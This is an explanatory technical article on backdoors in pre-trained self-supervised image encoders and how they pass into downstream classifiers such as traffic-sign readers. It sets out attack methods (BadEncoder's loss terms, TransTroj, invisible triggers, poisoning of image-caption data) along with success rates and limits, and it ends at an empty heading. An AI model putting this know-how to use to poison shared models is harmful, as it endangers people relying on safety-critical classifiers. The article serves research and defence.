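# The threat model for backdoored self-supervised encoders in safety-critical classifiers

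## How a pre-trained encoder becomes a classifier, and what the attacker wants

A backdoored encoder is a pre-trained neural network in which an attacker has planted a hidden response to a pattern they chose. An encoder, or backbone, turns an input such as a photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the input's content. It doesn't assign labels, so users build a downstream classifier on top of it for a specific task, such as reading traffic signs, finding tumours in tissue slides or checking a face against an identity record. Because pre-training is expensive and the resulting encoder is useful for many tasks, one organisation trains it once and many others reuse it. A backdoor in the encoder can therefore affect classifiers whose builders used only clean data and trained them correctly.

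The trigger is the pattern that activates the backdoor, and the target class is the label the attacker wants for triggered inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier whose trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The classifier recognized ordinary stop signs almost as accurately as a clean classifier did, but it classified about 90% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs. They controlled the whole classifier, including the labels. An attacker who tampers with an encoder has a harder job, because the user's labels do not exist yet when the attacker inserts the backdoor.

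### Pre-training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on data that nobody has labelled. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out one popular method, SimCLR. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ copies into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that feature vector into a shorter vector $z$. Training then consists of picking out, for each copy, the other copy of the same image from among all the rest. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of one image the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

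$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, so a copy is never compared with itself. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction behaves like a probability of choosing the right partner. The loss approaches zero as the fraction approaches 1, and it equals $\log(2N-1)$ when every candidate looks equally similar, which is about 9.7 for the largest batch that Chen's group tried, 8,192 images. Training lowers the loss over all matching pairs, and the developers then discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

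This formula uses no labels, which makes the data cheap but also means that any cue the two copies share can lower the loss, even one a person would consider meaningless. Chen and colleagues described a mild case. Crops of a single photograph tend to have the same colours, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart, so a network could solve the matching task while learning little about shapes. They suspected that this spoiled training with crops alone, and found that combining cropping with colour distortion gave much better features.

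Other methods learn from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the $N(N-1)$ mismatched pairs. Captions act as loose labels, but Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that scraped data of this kind goes to the learning algorithm without human review.

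### From encoder to classifier

The simplest method keeps the encoder frozen, meaning that the user doesn't change its weights. The user runs labelled images through the encoder and trains a small classifier, called the head, on only the resulting feature vectors. A linear head gives each class $c$ a score $w_c^\top v + b_c$ for the feature vector $v$ and picks the class with the highest score. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, a linear head on a frozen SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard network trained entirely with labels.

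With CLIP, the user may need no labelled images. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. A new image gets the class whose sentence vector is closest to the image's feature vector. A user with a few labelled examples can improve on hand-written sentences with a learned prompt. Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only a short string of vectors that replaces the words around the class name.

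In full fine-tuning, the user continues training on local data and updates every weight of the encoder along with the head. Intermediate options include freezing the early layers and training the later ones, or training a small set of added weights. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) noted in *Regula Sub-rosa* that Google's and Facebook's transfer-learning tutorials at the time suggested training only the last layer.

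Using a frozen encoder, a zero-shot classifier or a learned prompt leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so any backdoor an attacker planted in them stays intact. Full fine-tuning changes those weights and may weaken or erase the backdoor.

### Effectiveness and utility

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe the attacker as having an effectiveness goal and a utility goal. Write $f$ for the untampered encoder and $f'$ for the backdoored one. For a task $T$, let $h_T$ be the head that a user would train on $f$, and $h'_T$ the head that the same user would train on $f'$. Let $x \oplus e$ be the input $x$ with the trigger $e$ added, and $y^*$ the target class. Effectiveness then requires, for any input $x$ in the task that the attacker has in view,

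$$h'_T(f'(x \oplus e)) = y^*$$

Utility requires, for every task $T$, including those in which the attacker has no interest,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(h'_T \circ f') \approx \mathrm{Acc}_T(h_T \circ f)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_T$ is accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The second condition covers all tasks because a public encoder has many users, and a noticeable fault in any one application could draw attention to it.

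The attacker can achieve effectiveness without training either head because a head receives only the feature vector, never the image. Suppose that $f'$ gives triggered images nearly the same feature vector as a genuine photograph of the target class. A linear head's scores change only slightly when its input changes slightly, so a head that labels the photograph correctly will label the triggered images the same way, unless the photograph's feature vector is close to a boundary between classes. The user therefore completes the attack by training the head to label genuine photographs correctly. The attacker doesn't control that training. Carlini and Terzis observe that someone poisoning a labelled dataset can attach a wrong label directly, whereas someone poisoning an encoder can only move an image's feature vector and hope that the eventual classifier draws its boundaries as expected.

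A backdoored model can pass ordinary validation because the attacker preserves its utility, meaning its accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues modelled a suspicious user who tests the model on data that the attacker never sees and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$, which may come from domain knowledge, a service agreement or a simpler model trained in-house. The held-out images carry no trigger, so this test doesn't detect the backdoor. In a trial on handwritten digits, Gu's group planted a single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label.

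The user of a downloaded encoder is in an even weaker position, because the utility equation compares two encoders and the user usually has only one. If the provider is the attacker, it may never have released an untampered version.

### Backdoors before self-supervised encoders

The same 2017 work introduced the idea of a backdoor that passes from one model to the next. Gu's group imagined a user who downloads the backdoored network for American road signs, keeps the layers that extract features and retrains the others on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The Swedish classifier scored 74.9% on ordinary signs, compared with 72.7% for one built on a clean network, and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the attackers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. The abstract's figure of a 25% drop corresponds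 to this amplified version. In both versions, the trigger made the Swedish classifier err more often but did not steer signs to a label the attacker chose.

Two years later, Yao's group added a way to steer triggered inputs towards a target class. Their latent backdoor ties the trigger to the internal features of that class instead of to a label, so the released model need not include the class among its outputs. A user who later adds the class, such as a particular employee in a face-recognition system, unknowingly completes the backdoor. The attack relies on layers that the user keeps frozen, and it failed when users retrained every layer. Jia's group object that adapting it to a self-supervised encoder would require a large labelled dataset for the intended task, which an attacker may not have. Their own method alters the encoder directly so that the feature vectors of triggered images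 move towards those of a few target-class images. They present it as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. Carlini and Terzis, also in 2021, attacked through the training data instead.

### Who can plant the backdoor

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides these attacks into model poisoning, in which the attacker can interfere with the encoder's training or weights, and data poisoning, in which the attacker can only affect the pre-training dataset. The organisation that made the encoder can carry out model poisoning, and so can anyone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and publishes the result.

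| Attacker | What the attacker can access | What the attacker must know of the user's task | What the attacker cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted provider | The pre-training data, the architecture, the whole training process and the released weights | For a chosen label: the likely task and target class, and at least one image of that class | The user's data and the user's training |
| Third party who republishes an altered encoder | A clean copy of the encoder and some unlabelled images, perhaps not the original pre-training data | The same as the provider | The user's data and training, and the original copy that the provider still offers |
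| Contributor of poisoned data | A small share of the images or captions that the provider will collect | A label that users are likely to need, so as to choose matching images or captions | The user's data and training, the provider's training run and the rest of the dataset |

No attacker in the table interferes with the user's labelled data or the training of the downstream classifier, whereas in older attacks someone tampers with the classifier itself. A user therefore cannot rule out the attacks in the table by securing the local pipeline.

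Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the user's task. *DSBA* (2026) describes a provider with full control of pre-training and no knowledge of the downstream tasks. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attacker anticipates the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class well enough to gather a small dataset of the same sort, such as public chest X-rays with pneumonia if the eventual application is pneumonia detection. The paper does not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. An attacker who wants a specific label seems to need some such knowledge. A backdoor aimed at "speed limit" has no matching class in an X-ray classifier. A triggered X-ray might still get an unusual feature vector, but its label would depend on where the hospital's classifier head drew its boundaries.

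Yao's group point out that an attacker could also plant a backdoor for a class that no classifier yet contains, in case that class becomes worth attacking months or years later.

Jia's group state that their attack applies only when the user takes the encoder from an untrusted source, and *DSBA* has the same condition. Data poisoning can also affect encoders from honest providers, who may unknowingly collect poisoned images. However, a data poisoner has little control over training and can alter only a limited number of images. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the developer uses self-supervised learning but knows nothing else about the training process. Carlini and Terzis calculated that at the poisoning rates required by earlier attacks on labelled data, an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's dataset. They judged this unrealistic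 and considered attackers who alter between 100 and 10,000 images.

### Measuring an attack

An attack meets the utility goal when backdoored accuracy is close to clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier built on the untampered encoder, and backdoored accuracy is that of a classifier built on the backdoored encoder. Both are measured on the same untriggered test inputs.

The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. For a classifier $c$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$,

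$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i \oplus e) = y^*\right]$$

This number can mislead on its own, because a classifier would assign some inputs to the target class even without the backdoor. Jia and colleagues therefore also report a baseline, the success rate of the same trigger against a classifier built on the untampered encoder. In one experiment, the classifier reads digits in street photographs of house numbers, and the target class is the digit 1. With the backdoored encoder, 99.14% of triggered images were classified as 1. With the untampered encoder, 37.53% were, because 1 is the most common digit in the data. The clean classifier was also weak at this task, right on only 58.50% of ordinary images, and its mistakes presumably leaned towards the most common digit. The tampering accounts for the difference of about 62 percentage points.

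The attack success rate has a second weakness in that it counts images whose true label is the target class. A classifier that labels a real one as a one has done nothing wrong, triggered or not. Jin and colleagues add a stricter measure, the flip rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that move from a non-target prediction to the target class when the trigger appears. With $y_i$ for the true label of $x_i$,

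$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*,\; c(x_i) \neq y^*,\; c(x_i \oplus e) = y^*\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq y^*\}}$$

The gap between the two measures is widest when there are few classes. Suppose a tumour detector's target class is "no tumour" and half of the test images are free of tumours. The detector recognises 95% of those and wrongly clears 15% of the images that show a tumour. A trigger with no effect would have an attack success rate of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 15% = 55% and a flip rate of zero. Jin's group got a similar result when they ran the latent backdoor on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The attack success rate was 57.02%, as if the attack worked more often than not, but the flip rate was 1.89%, meaning that the trigger changed fewer than two in a hundred tumour images to "no tumour".

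Even a perfect backdoor could flip only 85% of tumour images in the invented detector. The detector misses the other 15% without any trigger, so they can never count as flips, but they stay in the denominator. A low flip rate may therefore reflect a poor classifier as well as a weak attack.

The flip rate still needs a baseline, because a sticker can confuse an untampered network just by covering part of the picture. When Gu's group put their yellow square on road signs, the untampered network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. Any of those errors that landed in the target class would count as flips. The most informative report of an attack would give the flip rates of both the backdoored and the untampered encoder, on the same images with the same trigger.

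### Adversarial examples and malicious files

An attacker can also mislead a classifier without tampering with its encoder. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to exploit the network's existing weaknesses and cause a wrong output. Public encoders make this easier, because the attacker can download and study the encoder that the victim uses. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, computed a single perturbation that could be added to any image, without using the downstream task, and tested it on encoders from fourteen pre-training methods. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the perturbation caused downstream classifiers to give a wrong answer between 61% and 88% of the time on average, depending on the method.

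*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make the classifier give a specific answer. The attacker picks a target image, and a generator computes a separate perturbation for each input so that the encoder gives the perturbed input nearly the same feature vector as the target. The attack almost always succeeded when the attacker's images and the user's task both came from CIFAR-10. When the task was recognising animals in a different dataset, the average success rate fell to 60.83%, ranging from 21.20% to 98.25% across encoders.

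The principle is the same as in a backdoor, so a targeted error doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the encoder. The attacks differ in what the attacker must do at the moment of attack. A backdoor's trigger is fixed in advance and can be as plain as a white square, so a person with a sticker can use it on any object. Lei's method has to process and alter each image before it reaches the encoder. Zhou's group also built a version that uses a visible patch, which suits physical use better, but it only changes the prediction without controlling what the new one is. Swapping the encoder for a trustworthy copy removes a backdoor but doesn't prevent adversarial examples, which work against the trustworthy copy too. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were solved, because they considered it normal for neural networks to detect a particular property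 of an input and treat it specially.

Malicious code in a model file is a conventional computer-security problem. Some file formats can hold instructions that run when a user loads the model, and those instructions can steal data or take over the machine regardless of what the network computes. An encoder's backdoor contains no such instructions because it is stored in the network's weights. Gu's group assumed that the user dictates the network's architecture, so their attacker could not add a component to detect the trigger and could only alter the weights. A scanner that searches for executable code will not detect this backdoor, and a file format that stores only numbers will not remove it, though it will keep out malicious code.

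## A tampered encoder behind a traffic-sign classifier

Much of the later work on tampered encoders takes its threat model from BadEncoder, an attack that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 and tested on tasks that included traffic-sign classification. Its forerunners include the work of Gu's and Yao's groups and *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019), which tested a backdoor on well-known networks trained on ImageNet and on a flower classifier built from one of them.

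The attacker, whether a provider or a third party, trains a finished, clean encoder a little further and so doesn't have to repeat the expensive original training run.

### The shadow dataset and the reference input

The shadow dataset consists of unlabelled images that stand in for everything the encoder will later process. The attacker uses each image twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added. A provider can use its own pre-training data, while a third party has to use other images.

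Keeping pre-training data secret gives a provider little protection against someone who alters and republishes its encoder. Jia's group attacked an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 using three shadow datasets of 10,000 images each. The attack success rate on traffic signs was 98.19% with images from the pre-training data, 97.52% with CIFAR-10 images the encoder had never seen, and 93.27% with photographs of food. Using food photographs reduced success more when the task was reading house numbers, from 98.30% to 84.80%.

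A reference input is a picture of the target class. If the target class is "stop sign", the attacker can download a photograph of a stop sign from the web. The attacker uses the picture's feature vector as the target for triggered images, in place of the false label they would use in a labelled dataset. Most of the experiments used a single reference input.

The latent backdoor attack of Yao and colleagues also needs labelled images from the non-target classes. Jia and colleagues gave it the same reference photograph and half of the labelled test signs from those classes. It succeeded on 12.63% of the remaining test signs, compared with 98.81% for BadEncoder.

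### Three loss terms

With $f$, $f'$ and $e$ as before, let $D$ be the shadow dataset and $r$ the reference input. With one reference input, the three quantities that the attacker tries to make small are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

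Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is again cosine similarity, so each term reaches its lowest value, −1, when the vectors it compares point the same way. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three terms.

$L_0$ pulls the feature vector of every triggered image towards that of the reference input. $L_1$ keeps the reference input's vector where the clean encoder put it, so that a classifier will still assign the input to the target class. $L_2$ keeps the vectors of ordinary images where they were, which preserves accuracy. Different vectors of equal quality would not be enough, because a zero-shot classifier compares image vectors with sentence vectors from a text encoder that the attacker does not change.

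An example with feature vectors of only two numbers shows how a user's classifier inherits the backdoor. Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose the encoder gives a stop sign the vector (1, 0) and a speed-limit sign the vector (0, 1). The user collects clean photographs, labels them correctly and trains a linear head, which ends up with these scores for a vector $v = (v_1, v_2)$:

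$$\text{score}_{\text{stop}} = v_1, \qquad \text{score}_{\text{speed limit}} = v_2$$

The speed-limit sign scores 0 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", so the head classifies it correctly. When someone attaches the trigger to the same sign, the altered encoder gives it the vector (0.99, 0.14). The head then scores it 0.99 for "stop" and 0.14 for "speed limit", and classifies it as a stop sign.

The user could not easily have trained a head that resists this. The boundary between the two classes runs along the diagonal, 45 degrees from the stop sign's vector (1, 0), and the triggered sign's vector is only 8 degrees from the stop sign's. To reject the triggered sign, the head would need a boundary within those 8 degrees, and it would then also reject any genuine stop sign whose vector differed from (1, 0) by the same amount.

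Jia and colleagues removed each loss term in turn to see whether the attack needed it. They used STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with "truck" as the target class. A classifier on the untampered encoder had a clean accuracy of 76.14% and assigned 10.38% of triggered images to "truck".

| Term removed | What the term secures | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
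|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ | Triggered images move to the reference input | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ | The reference input stays where it was | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ | Ordinary images stay where they were | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without $L_0$ there is no attack, because the clean encoder already satisfies the other two terms and training would not link the trigger to anything. Without $L_1$, the encoder can map the triggered images and the reference input to any shared feature vector. In the two-number example, it might map both to (0.6, 0.8), which satisfies $L_0$ perfectly, but the head would classify them as speed-limit signs.

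Removing $L_2$ also ruins the attack, even though the term exists to protect accuracy. An encoder that gave every image the reference input's vector would completely satisfy $L_0$ and $L_1$ but be useless. The experiment did not go that far, but accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points, and the weakened classifier no longer labelled the reference input as a truck. The attacker therefore needs to keep the encoder accurate for the attack to work, as well as to avoid suspicion.

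### Results on traffic signs

For the traffic-sign task, Jia's group used GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 sign categories and 12,600 test images. They trained an encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and tampered with it, then froze it and trained a small neural network on top as the head. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, and the target class was "priority sign", which tells drivers they have right of way.

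The classifier assigned 98.64% of the triggered test images to "priority sign", compared with 2.79% for a classifier built on the untampered encoder. The backdoored classifier's accuracy was 82.27%, slightly above the clean classifier's 81.84%. With an encoder pre-trained on STL-10, the attack succeeded on 95.04% of images, and accuracy again rose by about half a percentage point.

This target class is worrying because a vehicle that misreads a stop or yield sign as a priority sign may drive into crossing traffic. Misreading a speed-limit sign as a stop sign would more likely cause unexpected braking. The 98.64% is an average over all test signs, and Jia and colleagues give no separate figure for stop or yield signs.

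Tampering sometimes improved the encoder's accuracy. On the house-number task, accuracy rose from 58.50% to about 69%, so a user comparing the two encoders on that task would have chosen the backdoored one. Accuracy rose similarly in the other experiments that used small encoders trained by the group. The group suspects that many of the house-number pictures contain distracting digits and that the additional training produced features better suited to them.

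The group also altered copies of two encoders that large companies had released. On Google's SimCLR encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 98.93% of triggered signs, and accuracy rose from 76.53% to 78.42%. On CLIP's image encoder with a trained head, the attack succeeded on 99.33%, and accuracy fell from 82.36% to 82.14%. The group had no access to CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so they used CIFAR-10 as the shadow dataset. These experiments show what a third party could do to a well-known encoder before republishing it, but they are not evidence that the originals contain a backdoor.

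One altered encoder can also be used to attack several tasks at once. Jia's group attacked traffic signs, house numbers and STL-10 photographs, with a differently coloured square as the trigger for each. The attacks succeeded 93.35%, 100% and 100% of the time, respectively, and accuracy on traffic signs was 82.98%.

### How much depends on one photograph

In the two-number example, the head recognised the reference input as a stop sign. The attacker cannot guarantee this, because the user trains the head later, on different pictures. Jia and colleagues measured the effect with three photographs of trucks from the web. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with a backdoored encoder built around one of them, but only 11.64% and 0.23% of the time with the other two, because the downstream classifier did not recognise either as a truck. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%,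 so one recognisable photograph was enough.

The 0.23% success rate is far below the 10.38% of triggered images that a classifier on the clean encoder put in the truck class, which suggests that the trigger was still working. It probably pulled the images to the photograph's feature vector as intended, and the head then gave them the same wrong label it had given the photograph. The attack failed by the paper's measure, but a vehicle would still be acting on a wrong label. Attack success rate includes only images classified as the target class, so it can understate the harm from a backdoor that sends images to a different wrong class.

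### Would the attack work in a vehicle?

A clean accuracy of 81.84% means that the classifier misread about 2,300 of the 12,600 test signs with no attacker involved. The classifiers built on the Google and CLIP encoders had clean accuracies of 76.53% and 82.36%. CLIP's zero-shot classifier was right on only 29.83% of signs, though the attackers made it assign 99.82% of triggered images to "stop sign". None of these classifiers was accurate enough to use in a vehicle, so the results show that the attack works but not that it creates a hazard on the road.

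Fine-tuning the whole encoder easily produces a more accurate sign classifier. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with three common networks on GTSRB and reached clean accuracies between 98.54% and 99.08%. When they repeated the 2021 BadEncoder attack with full fine-tuning, its success rates on signs were 5.75%, 5.71% and 0.25%. Jia's group measured similar rates, 1.67% to 5.47%, for classifiers on untampered encoders, where any success is accidental. Across these experiments, the attack worked only on sign classifiers too inaccurate to deploy.

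Wang's group then presented TransTroj, an attack without this weakness. BadEncoder's trigger is a white square that has nothing to do with the target class and never appears in the user's training images, so the encoder can lose its response to the square as training continues. TransTroj first looks for a trigger that the clean encoder already responds to somewhat as it does to the target class, then alters the encoder to strengthen the resemblance. The user's training on genuine pictures of the target class then helps preserve the response to the trigger.

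On traffic signs, TransTroj's success rate after full fine-tuning was 100% for two of the three networks and 94.03% for the other, and the backdoored classifiers' accuracy was between 98.80% and 99.13%. These classifiers are much closer to something a manufacturer might use. However, the three networks were standard ImageNet models from public libraries, apparently trained with labels, so the result bears on shared encoders in general more than on self-supervised ones. The trigger is also a faint change to every pixel of the image, so an attacker could not put it on a physical sign and would have to alter the picture after the camera has taken it.

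Jia and colleagues describe BadEncoder's white square as physically realisable, but they stamped it onto image files, always in the same corner and at the same brightness. The square measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, almost 10% of its area. If a round sign filled the whole image, about half of the square would lie beyond the sign's edge, so a sticker on the sign could not reproduce it. A smaller square of 3 × 3 pixels, under 1% of the image, was enough when the encoder had been pre-trained on STL-10.

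### Tests with physical triggers

Researchers have tested backdoor triggers on real traffic signs, though against different kinds of models from the classifier discussed here. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted the trigger on signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and appears when the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They report that the attack worked in physical tests against several object detectors and against vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. It could make a model overlook a sign, see a sign on a blank board or misread one sign as another.

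The trigger's appearance changed with daylight, distance and lamp strength, so Yuan and colleagues photographed it under a range of conditions, generated intermediate versions and trained the model on all of them. They also sized it to fit within signs of any common shape. By their formula, the trigger takes up about 3% of the square around a sign that is as wide as it is tall, less than a third of the share that BadEncoder's square trigger covered in the main sign experiment. BadEncoder's training included no such variation in appearance, and its success on image files is a poor guide to how well a sticker would work outdoors.

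The attacker in *FIGhost* controls the whole training process and publishes a finished sign reader. The victim uses it unchanged, so the attacker can attach the label "stop" directly to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did in 2017. Yuan's group also list earlier physical triggers, including stickers, traffic cones, laser dots, footballs and balloons, and classify all of them as attacks on detectors or vision-language models. This work shows that a physical trigger can fool a sign reader that the attacker trained. It remains unclear whether such a trigger would still work after an honest user trained a new classifier on a tampered encoder, because the encoder attacks discussed here all add their triggers to image files.

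The task also differs. According to Yuan and colleagues, most systems recognise signs with an object detector, which finds the sign in a street scene before naming it. GTSRB images are already cropped around a single sign. A backdoor that works on cropped images might have a weaker or different effect when the sign is a small part of a larger picture.

### Less visible triggers

Much of the later work on tampered encoders focuses on making the trigger harder to see. *GhostEncoder* (2023) considers the same two attackers as BadEncoder, the provider and the third party, but hides the trigger in the image, much like a digital watermark.

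Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, asked why inconspicuous triggers that work well on ordinary classifiers often fail on self-supervised encoders. They tested several of these triggers in BadEncoder in place of the white square. Slightly warping the image gave an average success rate of 10.93% over six combinations of pre-training data and task, and two photographic colour filters gave 25.90% and 21.46%.

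Zhang's group explain this by how these encoders learn. SimCLR and similar methods train an encoder to give the same feature vector to altered copies of one image, including copies with changed colours. Suppose an encoder has learned this perfectly, so that the feature vectors of any two altered copies have a similarity of 1. If the trigger is one of those alterations, the triggered image must have the same feature vector as an ordinary copy, and the head cannot tell them apart. The group state as a theorem that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor with such a trigger in a perfectly trained encoder.

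Real encoders learn this only approximately, and the theorem describes the average better than individual cases. With the same pre-training data, one trigger from earlier work on data poisoning reached 97.95% on traffic signs and 16.85% on STL-10. One of the two colour filters reached 42.40% on signs and the other 2.50%.

The paper's own attack, INACTIVE, trains a small network to add changes that are barely visible but unlike the alterations used in pre-training. On traffic signs, it succeeded on 98.73% of images with an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and on 96.00% with Google's encoder. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy fell from 81.84% to 79.15%. This loss is not visible in the paper's averages because a gain on house numbers offsets it, leaving the backdoored encoder's average accuracy slightly above the clean encoder's.

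*DSBA*, from 2026, likewise computes a separate faint trigger for each image. Its success rate on signs ranged from 93.14% to 96.43%, depending on the pre-training data, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points in each case.

| Attack | Trigger | User's training | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues | White square | Frozen encoder | 81.84% | 82.27% | 98.64% |
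| BadEncoder, repeated by Wang and colleagues | Square patch | Full fine-tuning | 98.54% | 98.84% | 5.75% |
| TransTroj, Wang and colleagues | One faint pattern over the whole image | Full fine-tuning | 98.54% | 98.80% | 100% |
| INACTIVE, Zhang and colleagues | Faint changes computed for each image | Frozen encoder | 81.84% | 79.15% | 98.73% |
| *DSBA* | Faint changes computed for each image | Frozen encoder | 80.14% | 78.23% | 93.14% |

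The table gives GTSRB results for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, except in the two rows with full fine-tuning, which use a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Each group ran its own experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. *DSBA* includes a comparison with a method called IMPERATIVE, apparently an early version of INACTIVE, and reports a success rate of 82.45% on signs, about 16 points below the figure Zhang's group report for the same pair of datasets. Success rates that a group reports for a rival's method are best read with caution. This includes the BadEncoder figures from Wang's group, although a fall from 98.64% to 5.75% is too large to be explained by small differences in set-up.

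Less visible triggers are less practical for attacks on the road. INACTIVE and *DSBA*, like the adversarial examples of Lei and colleagues, have to process each picture before the classifier receives it, so a sticker would not work. An attacker who can alter pictures inside a vehicle's camera system has already broken into the vehicle, and could use those adversarial examples on an untampered encoder or replace the picture. Invisible triggers make more sense where the attacker legitimately supplies the image file, such as by uploading a photograph to an online service, and where a person might look at it.

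### Choosing a target class without knowing the task

Jia's group assume an attacker who chooses a task and a class within it, such as "stop sign" in traffic-sign recognition, and finds a reference input of that class. *INACTIVE* and *GhostEncoder* keep this assumption. Other papers claim that the attacker needs less knowledge. *DSBA*, for example, describes an attacker who knows nothing about downstream tasks, but in its supplementary material the attacker picks three to five reference inputs for each pair of task and target class. Such an attacker may never see the user's data but still has to guess what the user will want to classify.

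An attacker could avoid the guess by tying triggers to arbitrary feature vectors and then seeing which labels they produce, as an earlier attack called NeuBA does. Wang and colleagues found that NeuBA's vectors missed the region where the encoder placed pictures of dogs, so an attacker would not have been able to get the label "dog". On fully fine-tuned sign classifiers, NeuBA's success rate ranged from 7.71% to 67.91%, depending on the network.

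In TransTroj, the attacker targets a concept, such as "dog" or "yield sign", instead of a task. The attacker downloads about ten pictures of it and needs no information about the user's dataset. This can work because an encoder gives similar feature vectors to pictures of the same kind of thing, wherever they come from. Wang's group plotted the feature vectors of dog photographs from the web alongside those of CIFAR-10's dogs, and the two sets fell in the same region. A user's classifier head trained to recognise one set will usually recognise the other.

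The researchers tested this with three classes, "sunflower", "leopard" and "kangaroo", each of which appears in three different image collections. A backdoor for one class worked in classifiers for all three collections, with success rates between 97.24% and 100%. In another experiment, they planted five triggers in a single encoder, one of them for the yield sign, and fine-tuned it separately for five tasks. The yield-sign trigger succeeded on 99.98% of images. These results show that a correct guess carries over from one dataset to another. But the researchers knew in advance that every target class existed in the classifier they were attacking, so the experiments did not measure how often an attacker would guess correctly.

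Such a guess is easy for traffic signs, because almost any sign classifier will have a class for stop signs. It is harder when the attacker's target label depends on how the user has divided up the signs. One developer may give each speed limit its own class while another groups them all into one, and only the first classifier would have a class matching the target "speed limit 80". If no class fits the attacker's concept, the label again depends on the decision boundaries of the user's classifier head, so the result could be a harmless error or a stop sign that the vehicle ignores.

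## Poisoned images in the pre-training data

A data poisoner can plant a backdoor in an honest developer's encoder by publishing images or captions where the developer is likely to collect them. Unlike someone who alters a finished encoder, the poisoner can't test the backdoor until the developer releases the encoder.

### How training ties a trigger to a class

The pre-training data has no class labels, so the attacker links a trigger to a target class by making the two appear together. CLIP-style training matches images to their captions. Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred unrelated photographs, each with the same small patch and a caption about basketball. The patch is the only thing the photographs share, so the easiest way for the encoder to match them to their captions is to associate the patch with basketball. A new image with the patch then gets a feature vector close to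 those of basketball captions, and a zero-shot classifier labels it "basketball".

Carlini and Terzis point out that training could also lower the loss by moving the captions' vectors instead of the images'. An attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder therefore needs varied captions, so that moving one group of image vectors is easier than moving every caption vector.

In image-only training, the encoder learns to match two altered views of each image. The attacker adds the patch to genuine pictures of the target class, such as Rottweilers. The patch looks almost the same in both views, so detecting it helps the encoder match them. Because the patch appears only in pictures of Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with that class. Adding the patch to a picture of something else can then give that picture a representation close to those of Rottweilers.

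### Poisoned image-caption pairs

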